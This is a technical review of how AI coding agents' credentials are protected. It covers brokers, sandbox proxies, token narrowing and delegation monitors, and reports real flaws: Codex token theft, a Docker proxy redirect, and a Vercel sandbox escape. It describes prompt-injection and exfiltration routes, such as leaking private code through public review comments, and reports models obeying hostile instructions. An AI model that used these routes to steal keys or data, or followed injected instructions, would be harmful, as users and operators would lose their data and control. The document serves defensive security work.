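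Anthropic's objection also applies to its own solution. Someone has to decide which requests a broker forwards, and that decision assumes something about the harm a model can do with them. For instance, letting the publishing session in the earlier release example write to a repository assumes that this access is safe enough.

So the argument is a good reason to take the token out of the sandbox, but not to give the broker a broad token, since the token's scope may be the only limit left if the broker fails.

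### Taking a credential and using it in place

A compromised session can abuse a credential by copying it or by using it without copying it. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that copying is worse because malicious code can send the key to an outside service, where someone can use it long after the sandbox has stopped. A broker prevents the session from copying the credential but only limits the session's use of it.

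| What a compromised session tries to do | Broad token in the sandbox | Narrow token in the sandbox | Token held by a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse the access its job requires | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Use the account for something else | Possible | Blocked, unless a flaw widens the token | Possible only if the broker forwards the request |
| Give the token to a sibling or an outsider | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
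| Use the token after the session ends | Possible until the token expires or someone revokes it | Possible until the token expires or someone revokes it | Blocked |

The last column assumes a broker without flaws.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that Docker Sandboxes can connect a sandbox to the program that manages SSH keys on the host. Code in the sandbox can ask that program for signatures but can't read or copy the keys. Because a login needs only a signature, a compromised session could still log in to any machine that accepts one of the keys, if the sandbox's network rules allow the connection.

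Requests to web services are normally encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt a request, add the service's key and encrypt it again. Cloudflare (2026) makes this possible by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which the sandbox trusts. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox. When an operator replaces a service's key, the broker uses the new one from the next request, so the operator doesn't have to update any sandbox.

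This method requires customers to trust whoever runs the broker. Pluto Security, which tested Managed Agents, points out that Anthropic decrypts all outbound traffic from the sandbox and can therefore read the requests.

### An outside test of Managed Agents

Pluto Security created agents on the service in April 2026 and tested its limits from inside the sandbox. It found that credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox and that the agent could not list them. The proxy adds only the credential that matches the MCP server's address. An attacker who succeeded with prompt injection could still misuse the tools the agent already had, but could not steal a token from the vault.

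The vault protects only the credentials developers put in it. The agent could read environment variables, attached files and its own standing instructions, so a key stored in any of these was as exposed as it had been in Anthropic's first design.

When the researchers turned on the network controls, the sandbox could not look up internet addresses itself, a firewall blocked direct connections, and a proxy checked every request against the list of allowed sites. The researchers tried several ways around these layers, and all failed.

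By default, though, a new environment had unrestricted internet access. A compromised session could not send out a vault token, but it could send source code, customer data or any key stored outside the vault to any address. The default settings also turned on all eight built-in tools, including the shell, and let the agent use them without asking. Pluto calls restricting the network the most effective change a customer can make. Even a restricted sandbox may be able to reach some Anthropic servers that are not on the customer's list of allowed addresses.

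The default was safer for tools from MCP servers, the ones that use credentials from the vault, because a person had to confirm their use. That person could stop misuse that the vault cannot prevent, although people approve most such prompts.

Pluto's most serious finding for sibling sessions was that the customer's own key for the service gave access to all the agents, sessions and event logs in a workspace. Anthropic offered no way to limit the key to particular agents. The vault doesn't protect this key, because the customer's application uses it from outside to start sessions. Anyone who stole it could do what Anthropic had feared an attacker would do with tokens from the old container. Customers could limit the damage by keeping unrelated projects in separate workspaces.

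A broker also can't stop sessions that share it from using each other's credentials. In a Managed Agents group, a compromised thread can use any of the group's credentials through the proxy, including those meant for another thread's task.

### Codex and a token exposed during setup

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex ran each task in a container that copied the user's repository and logged in to GitHub with a short-lived token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The token was inside the container, and in March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust reported that an attacker could steal it.

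MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed* reports BeyondTrust's explanation that Codex did not properly check the name of a Git branch (a separate line of work in a repository) before using it, so the container could run part of a name as a command. Claw Times adds that this happened while Codex was setting up the container. The mistake was in the platform's ordinary code, so the attack would have worked even with a model that never followed hostile instructions.

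The token's short life gave limited protection. SecurityWeek reports that BeyondTrust's researchers automated the theft and compromised several users who worked with the same repository. VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* reports that an attacker who had stolen a developer's Codex login could also recover GitHub tokens from the logs of earlier tasks.

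OpenAI has fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists the fixes as stronger input checks, shell escaping (which makes the shell treat special characters as plain text) and tighter token controls. The first two close the route that BeyondTrust found. The token controls would also help against other routes, because they reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token.

With a broker, the container would have held no GitHub token for the attacker's commands to read. The attacker could still have used the broker to read or change the repository, but only while the container was running. Anthropic's April design also used a repository token during setup, so it depended on handling the token safely before the agent started work.

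### A broker that sent the key to the wrong address

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in small virtual machines. The developer stores a key on the host, and the agent gets only a placeholder. A proxy on the host intercepts the agent's requests and replaces the placeholder with the real key.

A kit, a packaged configuration for an agent, determines where the proxy sends each key, and developers can download kits made by other people. In version 0.43.0, released in September 2026, Docker added a consent system for these kits. The developer approves a service and the addresses that may receive its key, and Docker records both.

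Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy never used the recorded addresses. It checked only whether the developer had approved the service, and took the address from the current version of the kit. A kit could therefore get one honest approval and then use a later update to redirect the developer's real key, as Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes.

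Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), Docker showed no new prompt, and the key arrived unencrypted at a test server that Kennedy had never approved. The log showed that the connection was allowed but didn't show that the proxy had added a key to it. Deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval.

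The proxy was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had permission to use the key, and the kit supplied the destination. In a capability design, the approval would be a single reference that combined the key with the approved address, so an updated kit would have no way to send the key elsewhere. Anthropic's vault proxy is closer to this design because it matches each credential to a server's address.

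The virtual machine worked as intended. The agent never had the key, and the key could leak without anyone compromising the session. The flaw is worse than the misuse a broker is expected to allow, because the attacker gets a copy of the key.

Docker's default settings increased the damage. A stored key is available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer limits it to one, so a kit in one sandbox could leak a key that all the others used. The damage also depended on the key's scope. The Hacker News notes that a developer's GitHub token typically allows changes to all of that developer's repositories. A token for one repository would have leaked just as easily but allowed much less harm, which is a strong argument for narrowing tokens even when a broker holds them.

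Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) reports that the proxy now enforces the approved addresses, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth. OAuth lets users authorise an app without giving it their password. Docker treats an approval that lists no addresses as missing.

According to Docker's release notes, the company had fixed a similar problem four weeks earlier in custom secrets, a separate feature for keys that don't fit the usual system. From version 0.51.0, the proxy no longer inserts a custom secret that has no specified destination. Docker tied keys to their destinations in each feature separately, much as OpenClaw had to add the same sandbox check to one route after another.

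On the newer CVSS scale, Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, the figure in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). Both scores count as medium. Kennedy and Docker disagree on whether to include harm to the account behind the stolen key. Including it makes more sense, since the key is hidden to protect that account. On the older scale, Kennedy scores the flaw 8.2, which is high. Thirteen services share the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only the one for Anthropic. Nobody has reported a real attack.

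### An approved server that passed data on

A broker depends on the network controls around it. Vercel Sandbox adds credentials to requests at the edge of the sandbox's network, where a firewall can first check each request's address, path and method. Vercel allows unrestricted internet access by default, but customers can limit a sandbox to a list of approved domains.

In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a way around such a list. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the problem lay in how servers handle digital certificates. While processing a certificate from the sandbox, an approved server could contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox's filter did not block this because the sandbox itself had connected only to an approved address. The approved server was a confused deputy, as Artifactory had been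 at OpenAI.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond when Smalley asked for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out.

Vercel already knew this kind of failure was possible. In August it had offered $1 million in a public challenge to hackers, and it warned in the announcement that an agent can escape containment through a single network path that the security model does not cover.

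A key that Vercel adds at the firewall is never inside the sandbox, so the agent could not send it out this way, but it could still send out data it had obtained with that key. If a broker lets a session read a private repository, for example, the code enters the sandbox, and only the network controls keep it there.

### CapSeal and typed operations

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, try to limit how a session can use a credential as well as prevent it from copying one. Their broker does not forward whatever request the agent writes. It accepts only typed operations, whose form and permitted values it knows in advance. A request goes through these steps:

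1. The session registers with the broker, which identifies the calling process through the operating system instead of trusting the name it gives.
2. The session asks for a capability to do one kind of thing, such as sending a certain request to a certain service.
3. A policy grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. The session uses the capability and supplies the content of the request.
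5. The broker checks the request, adds the secret and carries out the action.
6. The broker records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering.

For a web request, the capability specifies the method, server, path and content format. The broker also rejects any login credentials that the agent adds itself. That rule would have blocked the earlier attack in which Claude uploaded a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account, if all of the session's traffic had to go through the broker.

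For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. The capability restricts which server and user name can be used, how the command starts, how many arguments it takes and how much output it returns. The broker also checks the server's cryptographic identity, so that another server can't impersonate it by using its name. Docker gives the agent access to signatures, but Jin and colleagues decided against this because it would be hard to limit what the agent did with them.

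The broker also ties each capability to one session and one connection. Every use needs a new sequence number, a recent timestamp and a value the session has not used before. The capability expires after a set time or number of uses. A sibling that found a copy on a shared disk therefore could not use it, whereas it could use a copied bearer token.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype and compared it with two baselines that gave the agent the key directly. They used fixed prompts to ask the agent to do legitimate work, reveal the key or use it for something forbidden.

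| Test | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals the web service key | 100% | 0% |
| Agent reveals the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Agent succeeds in a forbidden use of either key | 0% | 0% |
| Agent completes legitimate work with either key | 100% | 100% |

The first row is good evidence that the broker prevents copying. The third row doesn't show whether typed operations prevent misuse, because there was no misuse in the baselines to prevent. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% for the forbidden uses, which is what zero successes in about 100 trials would give. To test the main advantage of typed operations, they would need attacks that succeed against an ordinary broker.

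CapSeal adds little delay. Across 500 measured requests of each kind, it added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. This almost doubled the time for a web request, which took only 0.160 milliseconds without CapSeal because the server was on the same machine. A request over the internet usually takes far longer, so the added delay would rarely be noticeable.

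Writing the rules will probably take more work. Someone has to define each operation before the agent can use it, which is practical for an agent that makes a few predictable calls. But a coding agent may need dozens of services and commands in a day, and a developer who tires of defining them may write rules that are too broad. The typed version of "post a release" would also let through a bad release that the planning session approved because of a false test report.

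CapSeal checks the server's address, which Docker's proxy did not do. But Docker had designed its consent system for the same purpose and even stored the addresses, so including the check in a design doesn't guarantee that the code will enforce it. Jin and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not control the host, and they do not cover isolation between customers who share a broker, which a large agent platform would need.

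Tying capabilities to sessions also makes delegation harder. A planning session that holds a capability for a repository can't pass a narrower version to the publishing session, because that version wouldn't work there. The publishing session has to register and request its own capability, and its access depends on the broker's policy, which may contain no information about the task.

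## Macaroons and OAuth token exchange: narrowing a token before passing it on

Unlike CapSeal, some designs let a planning session hand part of its access to a child. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for a program in the middle to give someone else limited access to a service. The program can forward their requests, as a credential broker does, have the service issue a narrower credential, or make the narrower credential itself without contacting anyone. OAuth token exchange is a version of the second approach that uses a central server, and macaroons are the paper's design for the third.

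### What a token can limit

In the earlier release example, the testing session had no token. Suppose it now has to download the code itself from a repository named "shop". The planning session could limit its token in six ways before passing it on.

| Limit | Setting for the testing session | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read | Changing code or posting a release |
| Resources | The shop repository | Reading the company's other repositories |
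| Intended recipient | The repository's host | Using the token at another service |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | Using the token after the job ends |
| Further delegations | One | Passing access down a long chain of child sessions |
| Key holder | The testing session's own key | A sibling using a copy of the token |

A limit on a token works only if the service that receives the token checks that limit. Docker's proxy had a list of approved addresses for each key but never checked it.

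### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a bearer token that carries a list of restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. It relies on a keyed hash (HMAC), a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work out the key from the value.

The repository's host starts with a secret root key, K, and an identifier that lets it find K again. The first signature is S₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one, so S₁ = HMAC(S₀, first caveat). The holder then adds the caveat to the list in plain text and replaces S₀ with S₁. Later caveats are added the same way, and the macaroon always contains only the latest signature.

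Suppose the host gives the planning session a macaroon at 14:00. The planning session narrows it for the testing session, which narrows it again for a child session that reads test data.

| Holder | Caveats added at this step | Signature the holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Repository is shop; action is read, write or release; time is before 18:00 | S₃ |
| Testing | Action is read; time is before 14:30 | S₅ |
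| Testing's child | Folder is "tests"; time is before 14:10 | S₇ |

When the testing session makes a request, the host looks up K, recomputes signatures S₀ to S₅ and compares S₅ with the signature in the macaroon. It then checks that the request satisfies all five caveats.

To use planning's wider token, the testing session would need S₃. It has S₅, which planning computed in two steps:

- S₄ = HMAC(S₃, "action is read")
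- S₅ = HMAC(S₄, "time is before 14:30")

The testing session knows both caveats, but it can't reverse the hash to get S₄ or S₃. If it deletes the 14:30 caveat, the host will compute S₄ as the final signature, which won't match S₅. Adding a caveat with a later time doesn't help either, because every caveat has to hold. As Madden (2024) notes in a talk also titled *Macaroons*, the earliest expiry time is the one that applies. The child session likewise can't get from S₇ back to S₅.

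*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studies the design formally, and Birgisson and colleagues report complete security proofs for three versions of it. The proofs cover the signatures but not which caveats a developer should add. If a host introduces a "delete" operation, for instance, old macaroons that don't restrict actions could permit it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the host refuse new operations to old macaroons.

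Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can forge macaroons, so only the host can check them. Public-key signatures would let other services check too, but they are slower. On the 2014 test machine, one keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature took 458 microseconds. Speed is a weaker argument for macaroons here than it was for busy web services, because an agent already waits seconds for its model.

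### Conditions that another service confirms

Some caveats require proof from a third party, which could help with the false test report in the release example. Suppose the operator gives planning a separate macaroon for releases, with the condition that an independent build server has tested the code. It would work as follows:

1. The operator picks a new secret key and encrypts it twice, once for the build server (together with the condition) and once with the macaroon's current signature. Both encrypted copies go into the caveat.
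2. The publishing session sends the build server its copy. The server decrypts it, checks the condition and uses the key to make a second macaroon as proof.
3. The build server can add its own caveats to the proof, such as the exact version it tested and an expiry time five minutes away.
4. The publishing session ties the proof to its release macaroon, so that nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere, and sends both to the host.
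5. The host recomputes the signatures, which lets it decrypt the other copy of the key and check the proof.

The host needs no relationship with the build server. The planning session can't remove the condition, so a false report from the testing session is no longer enough to release bad code. A hostile package that passes the build server's tests would still get through.

### Token exchange through a central server

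In OAuth, an authorization server normally issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to exchange one token for another at such a server. The request includes a token for the party being represented, usually the user, and can include a second token for the party acting on their behalf. It can also specify the new token's scope and target service. If its policy allows the request, the server returns the new token.

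The new token can express delegation or impersonation. With delegation, it names both the user and the testing session. With impersonation, it names only the user, so the repository's host can't tell the session from the user.

Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might be narrower than the old one and suggest using scopes to limit abuse. But the standard does not require the new scope to fit within the old one. A child session could therefore request more access than its parent had, and whether it succeeds depends on the server's policy. An operator who wants children to stay within their parents' limits has to write a server policy that enforces this.

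The standard also lets a token record a chain of actors. If the planning session receives a token from the user and exchanges it for one that the testing session will use, the new token can list testing as the current actor and planning as an earlier one. However, the earlier actors are "informational only", and a service must not use them to decide on access. The host is allowed to consider the user and the testing session but not the planning session, so if the server issues too broad a token, the host can't use the chain to correct the mistake.

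*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating such chains. The draft proposes six versions, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents.

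The operator decides whether the server must verify the identity of the program making the request. If the server doesn't, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. OpenAI's agents became administrators of Artifactory through a flaw in a related function, token renewal.

A central server can log every delegation and refuse any of them, whereas the planning session can narrow a macaroon and pass it to the testing session without notifying anyone else. But with a central server, each delegation requires a request to it, so delegation stops when the server is down.

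GitHub also issues narrowed tokens centrally, though not through this standard. An account owner installs a GitHub App with certain permissions. The app can then request tokens that last one hour and limit each to some of the repositories and permissions the owner granted. GitHub won't issue a token that exceeds the owner's grant, whereas token exchange leaves that limit to policy. But the holder can't narrow the token further, so Planning would have to get each child's token from whatever program holds the app's private key.

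GitHub's permissions are also fairly coarse. Releases fall under the same permission as a repository's contents, so a token that can post a release can also change code, unless another rule such as branch protection prevents it. An hour is also long enough for an automated attack, as BeyondTrust's theft of short-lived tokens from Codex showed.

### Tokens tied to a key or a recipient

A sibling that copies a macaroon or an ordinary OAuth token can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by tying the token to a key. The session creates a key pair, and the authorization server links the token to the public key. With every request, the session sends a short proof signed with the private key, so a sibling that has only the token can't produce one. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier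 and a hash of the token.

This doesn't stop code that runs where the key is available. Fett and colleagues note that a malicious script in a web page can sign with the key even if it can't copy it. They think a defence at this level is most likely infeasible and leave the problem out of scope. The script can also sign proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere with the token, unless the server requires each proof to include a value that the script can't predict.

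A compromised testing session is in much the same position as that script. If the key is an ordinary file on a shared disk, sibling sessions can copy it along with the token, so tying the token to the key achieves nothing.

Limiting a token to one recipient addresses a different risk, that the service receiving it will use it elsewhere. If the planning session sends a token to a hostile MCP server, that server could try it at the repository's host. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended service when they request a token. MCP servers must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass a client's token on to another service. They need a separate token to call that service.

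Fett and colleagues found recipient limits too cumbersome for many deployments and recommended key-bound tokens as the simpler protection. MCP's recipient rule is worth the trouble for agents, which may connect to many servers whose operators they have little information about. But the rule doesn't separate sibling sessions that use the same MCP server, because that server is the correct recipient for both of their tokens.

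### Standards drafts for agents that delegate

The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, took up the subject of agents acting for users in June 2026. By July there were several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, according to one of them, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). Individual drafts have no formal standing as standards.

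Several proposals combine offline narrowing with keys. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and that limit lifetime and the number of further delegations. The planning session makes a token that names the testing session's public key, and signs it with the planning session's private key. The testing session then presents the whole chain of tokens and signs a proof for the particular tool and arguments it wants to use.

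A service can check this chain with only the original issuer's public key. It verifies each signature and checks that no token grants more than the one before it. It must refuse the request if it finds a type of restriction it doesn't recognise, because ignoring the restriction would widen the token. Each child token also contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a chain for a different task.

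Unlike a macaroon, the chain in Niyikiza's design includes the parent's token. Madden asked on the OAuth mailing list what would stop a child session from using that token. Niyikiza replied (2026) that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent may create several children and continue working, but that using one requires the parent's private key. The testing session therefore receives the parent's token but not the key, whereas with a macaroon it never receives the secret needed to use the parent's. In both cases the planning session has to keep its own secret away from the testing session.

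*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar chain of key-bound tokens. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) also proposes that services check offline that authority never grows from one step to the next, and it includes limits on magnitude as well as scope and time. *AIP* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind proposed delegation tokens based on macaroons, but without a protocol or implementation. *AIP* uses Biscuit, a public-key relative of macaroons, for longer chains.

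The basic idea therefore has a lot of support, but the details are unsettled. Niyikiza's draft has a reference implementation, but formal verification of its central rule was still in progress in June. The rule is that a child's permissions must fit within its parent's. This is harder to check than a signature, because the service has to compare every kind of restriction with every other kind that could replace it.

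### When a narrower token doesn't help

Narrowing a token fails if the child can read the parent's token. The planning session could give the testing session a read-only macaroon, but if the planning session's own macaroon is in an environment variable that the testing session inherits, the testing session can use that one instead. The sessions therefore need separate files and environments before narrowing can work. Even then, Anthropic objects, choosing a scope means guessing what a model can do with it.

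Revoking a single macaroon is also difficult. A forwarder like Redell's can cut off the publishing session at any moment. With a macaroon, the host can delete the root key from its database, but this cancels the planning session's token and every token made from it. To cancel only the testing session's token, the host would need a record that it exists. The planning session could instead add a caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a revocation service, but then the system depends on a central server again.

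Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and recommends short token lifetimes, describing the trade-off as inherent in offline checking. Jones and colleagues explain that in token exchange the old and new tokens aren't tightly linked, so cancelling the planning session's token cancels the testing session's only if the operator's system provides for it. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token is useful, but a few seconds can be enough to do damage, as at PocketOS.

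A scope also can't express a purpose. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) compares a scope to permission to enter a building, which doesn't distinguish a visitor coming for a meeting from one planning to renovate the fifth floor. The publishing session's token permits any release in the shop repository, including a release of hostile code. Niyikiza's tokens can restrict a call's arguments, but not which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often.

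Goswami proposes tying each action to the user's stated intent and to a step in an approved workflow. A library inside each agent's process computes a checksum of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, and the authorization server uses the checksum to verify the agent's identity. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every attack in the test set and added less than two milliseconds of delay. The proposal is also an IETF draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026).

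This should work best for agents that follow a fixed procedure. Coding agents often choose each step as they go, so nobody can approve the whole workflow beforehand. The checksum can show that someone has replaced an agent or changed its tools, but a hostile sentence in a file the agent reads may not change anything the checksum covers. The library must also be tamper-proof, which is hard to ensure if the agent can run arbitrary commands in the same environment. Some research designs instead attach a purpose to each grant.

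Several narrow tokens can together give a session broad access. If one token lets a session read a private repository and another lets it post comments in a public one, the session can publish the private code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on such combinations and enforcement while the agent runs as the two main unresolved gaps.

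OAuth can make the problem worse. In token exchange, a request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If a planning session needs to read from a repository and write to a package registry, a single request for both covers reading and writing at both services, which is four rights instead of two. Separate requests avoid this. Access can also build up over time, because the Agentic AI Foundation says MCP clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more.

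Private code can reach the public repository even if an operator gives the two repository tokens to different sessions. If the session that reads the code reports to planning, and planning writes instructions for the session that posts comments, the code can pass through those messages without either session sharing its token.

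## DelegateGuard, AgentCap and tracked capabilities: research designs for agents that delegate

A service that receives a token can inspect only the request that came with it. The harness can enforce finer limits because it handles each tool call before the call takes effect and can identify the session that made it. Several research designs from 2026 put a check at this point. Three popular toolkits for building agents have no such check by default.

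### An exposed tool is not a capability

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether anything checks a tool call's arguments, such as the account number or amount, against a policy before the tool runs.

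LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but none checks argument values by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. LangChain usually checks that the arguments have the right form, but a correctly formatted account number can still be the wrong one. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action and relies on the scope of the developer's key, then passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplied. Developers can add their own checks, so Mellafe Zuvic describes the findings as design choices, not vulnerabilities.

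An exposed tool is not a capability in the strict sense, although the audit calls the choice of tools "capability gating", because permission to act is separate from naming what to act on. An exposed refund tool permits refunds in general, and the model names the account, much as Tymshare's users named a file for Hardy's compiler. The tool would be closer to a capability if the developer fixed the account in advance and gave the model no way to name another.

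Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It checks that the policy lists the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values and that any payment is within a limit. It also requires a key that prevents duplicate actions. It refuses any call that doesn't meet these conditions or that causes an error. The policy must never come from the model's output, because text that corrupted a call could then corrupt the policy too.

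In one test, LangChain executed a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call. None of 48 hand-written attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, although they had exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which accepted an amount that was not a number. Another model then adapted its attempts over 40 rounds using the reasons for each refusal, but all 29 of its unauthorised calls failed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate calls.

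In a companion test of 27 models, an attacker presented an unauthorised action as part of the task. Cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. This matters for delegation because a developer may well give routine child sessions a cheaper model.

ScopeGate suits payments because a merchant knows its own account numbers and can list them as approved values. In a coding session, the most dangerous argument is often the code itself, and nobody can list all the code that should be approved.

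### DelegateGuard: grants that only get narrower

ScopeGate checks single calls but not what one agent may pass to another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for delegation. A trusted component called an adapter turns the user's authorisation into a root grant with five parts. The examples below show what a grant for reviewing code might contain.

| Part of the grant | What it limits | Example |
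|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the session may use the data | Reviewing one proposed change |
| Labels | Which kinds of data it may use | Source code of the shop repository |
| Operations | What it may do with the data | Read and transmit |
| Destinations | Where the data may go | The change's review comments |
| Depth | How many times sessions may delegate further | Once |

A session can delegate only a grant that fits within its own, so a child never gets a destination its parent lacks. The monitor runs outside the model and checks every action that moves data. It permits the action only if the session's grant covers it and an unbroken chain of active grants leads back to the root.

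If someone cancels a task, the monitor revokes its grant and every grant derived from it. A child session may still be queued at that point, and when it starts later, its request fails even if the destination is still on an approved list. DelegateGuard can revoke the derived grants because, unlike a macaroon's issuer, it has a record of who delegated to whom.

Tran-Truong and colleagues first confirmed that the monitor follows its own rules: it allowed all 45 legitimate actions and refused all 45 violations. They describe this as a check of the implementation, not of its resistance to attack. They then gave hostile instructions to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor refused every one of these actions. Both models are much weaker than the ones in current coding agents, so these rates are weak evidence of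 how often those agents would obey.

A more demanding test compared DelegateGuard with four baselines across 450 runs. The runs covered five kinds of work, and each used a single worker, a chain of three agents or two workers that shared memory.

| Monitor | What it checks | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 73% | 100% |
| Static allowlist | Whether the destination is on a list for this kind of work | 20% | 100% |
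| Label-flow control | Whether the destination is cleared for the data's label | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | Whether the outgoing data contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | The grant and its chain | 20% | 100% |

On this measure DelegateGuard is no better than a plain allowlist of destinations. It did better in ten other cases, all of which it refused and the allowlist permitted. In five, a worker tried to send data after someone had cancelled its task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. The researchers chose these cases because an allowlist can't express the rules they break, so DelegateGuard's perfect score is unsurprising. But a child that keeps working after its parent's task has ended is a realistic problem.

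The result also depends on the adapter. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the root grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. Each decision takes only one or two microseconds, so the monitor adds almost no delay, and the effort goes into writing good grants and labelling data correctly.

### Proposition 1: a permitted destination that outsiders can read

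All of DelegateGuard's leaks in the 450 runs came from code review. The session had permission to post review comments on a public repository, where an attacker could read them. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks.

The monitor's decision depends on who holds the grant (h), the purpose (p), the operation (o), the data's labels (L), the destination (s) and the chain of delegation. It does not depend on the message's content or length. If the monitor permits a harmless comment with the values (h, p, o, L, s), it must also permit a private file with the same values and delegation chain. If outsiders can read s, the file becomes public. Using only these inputs, the monitor cannot block the file without also blocking the comment.

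Accurate labels would help if the secret had a label that the comments weren't allowed to use, because L would then change. DelegateGuard can't rely on this, since the untrusted session declares the labels and can leave one out. Even with accurate labels, a useful review may need to quote private code, and two quoted lines have the same label as a whole file.

Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated the attacks on three other kinds of work with publicly visible destinations, and 36 of 84 succeeded. When they treated every approved destination as internal, no attacks succeeded. Permitted destinations are therefore dangerous when outsiders can see them, and an operator can often change who sees them, for example by sending review comments to a private channel first.

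When the text has to be public, something must check its content. The output monitor did this and stopped every leak, but it also stopped most legitimate work. It had an advantage a real monitor would lack, because the test secret contained a marker to search for. A session could paraphrase real source code or post it in pieces.

### AgentCap: a short-lived token for each action

Like CapSeal, AgentCap ties each token to a session, but it applies to tool calls in general. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place it in a wrapper around MCP tools. For each call, the agent declares what it intends to do, choosing from a fixed list. AgentCap then checks the call against a policy, which can require that:

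- the agent has completed certain earlier steps, such as looking up a record before changing it
- the agent does not hold two dangerous permissions at once, such as access to private data and the ability to send messages outside
- the value of a sensitive argument comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only from an email or web page the agent has read
- the agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, is high enough

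If the call passes, AgentCap issues a token that expires after a short time and a set number of uses. The tool accepts the call only with a valid token. A compromised session can declare any intent, so most of the protection has to come from the other rules. The check on sensitive arguments is a limited form of the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed for confused deputies.

In AgentCap, a parent can pass a token to its child, but the child's copy must be for the same action and resource, with no more time or uses than the parent's. This is less flexible than DelegateGuard's narrowing, because a planning session with permission to write anywhere in a repository could not narrow its token to one folder. Tokens also work only within their own chain of parents and children. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session.

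Suresh and Gao used two benchmarks that hide hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. AgentDojo covers office work, banking and travel. InjecAgent covers attacks that cause direct harm or steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
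| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
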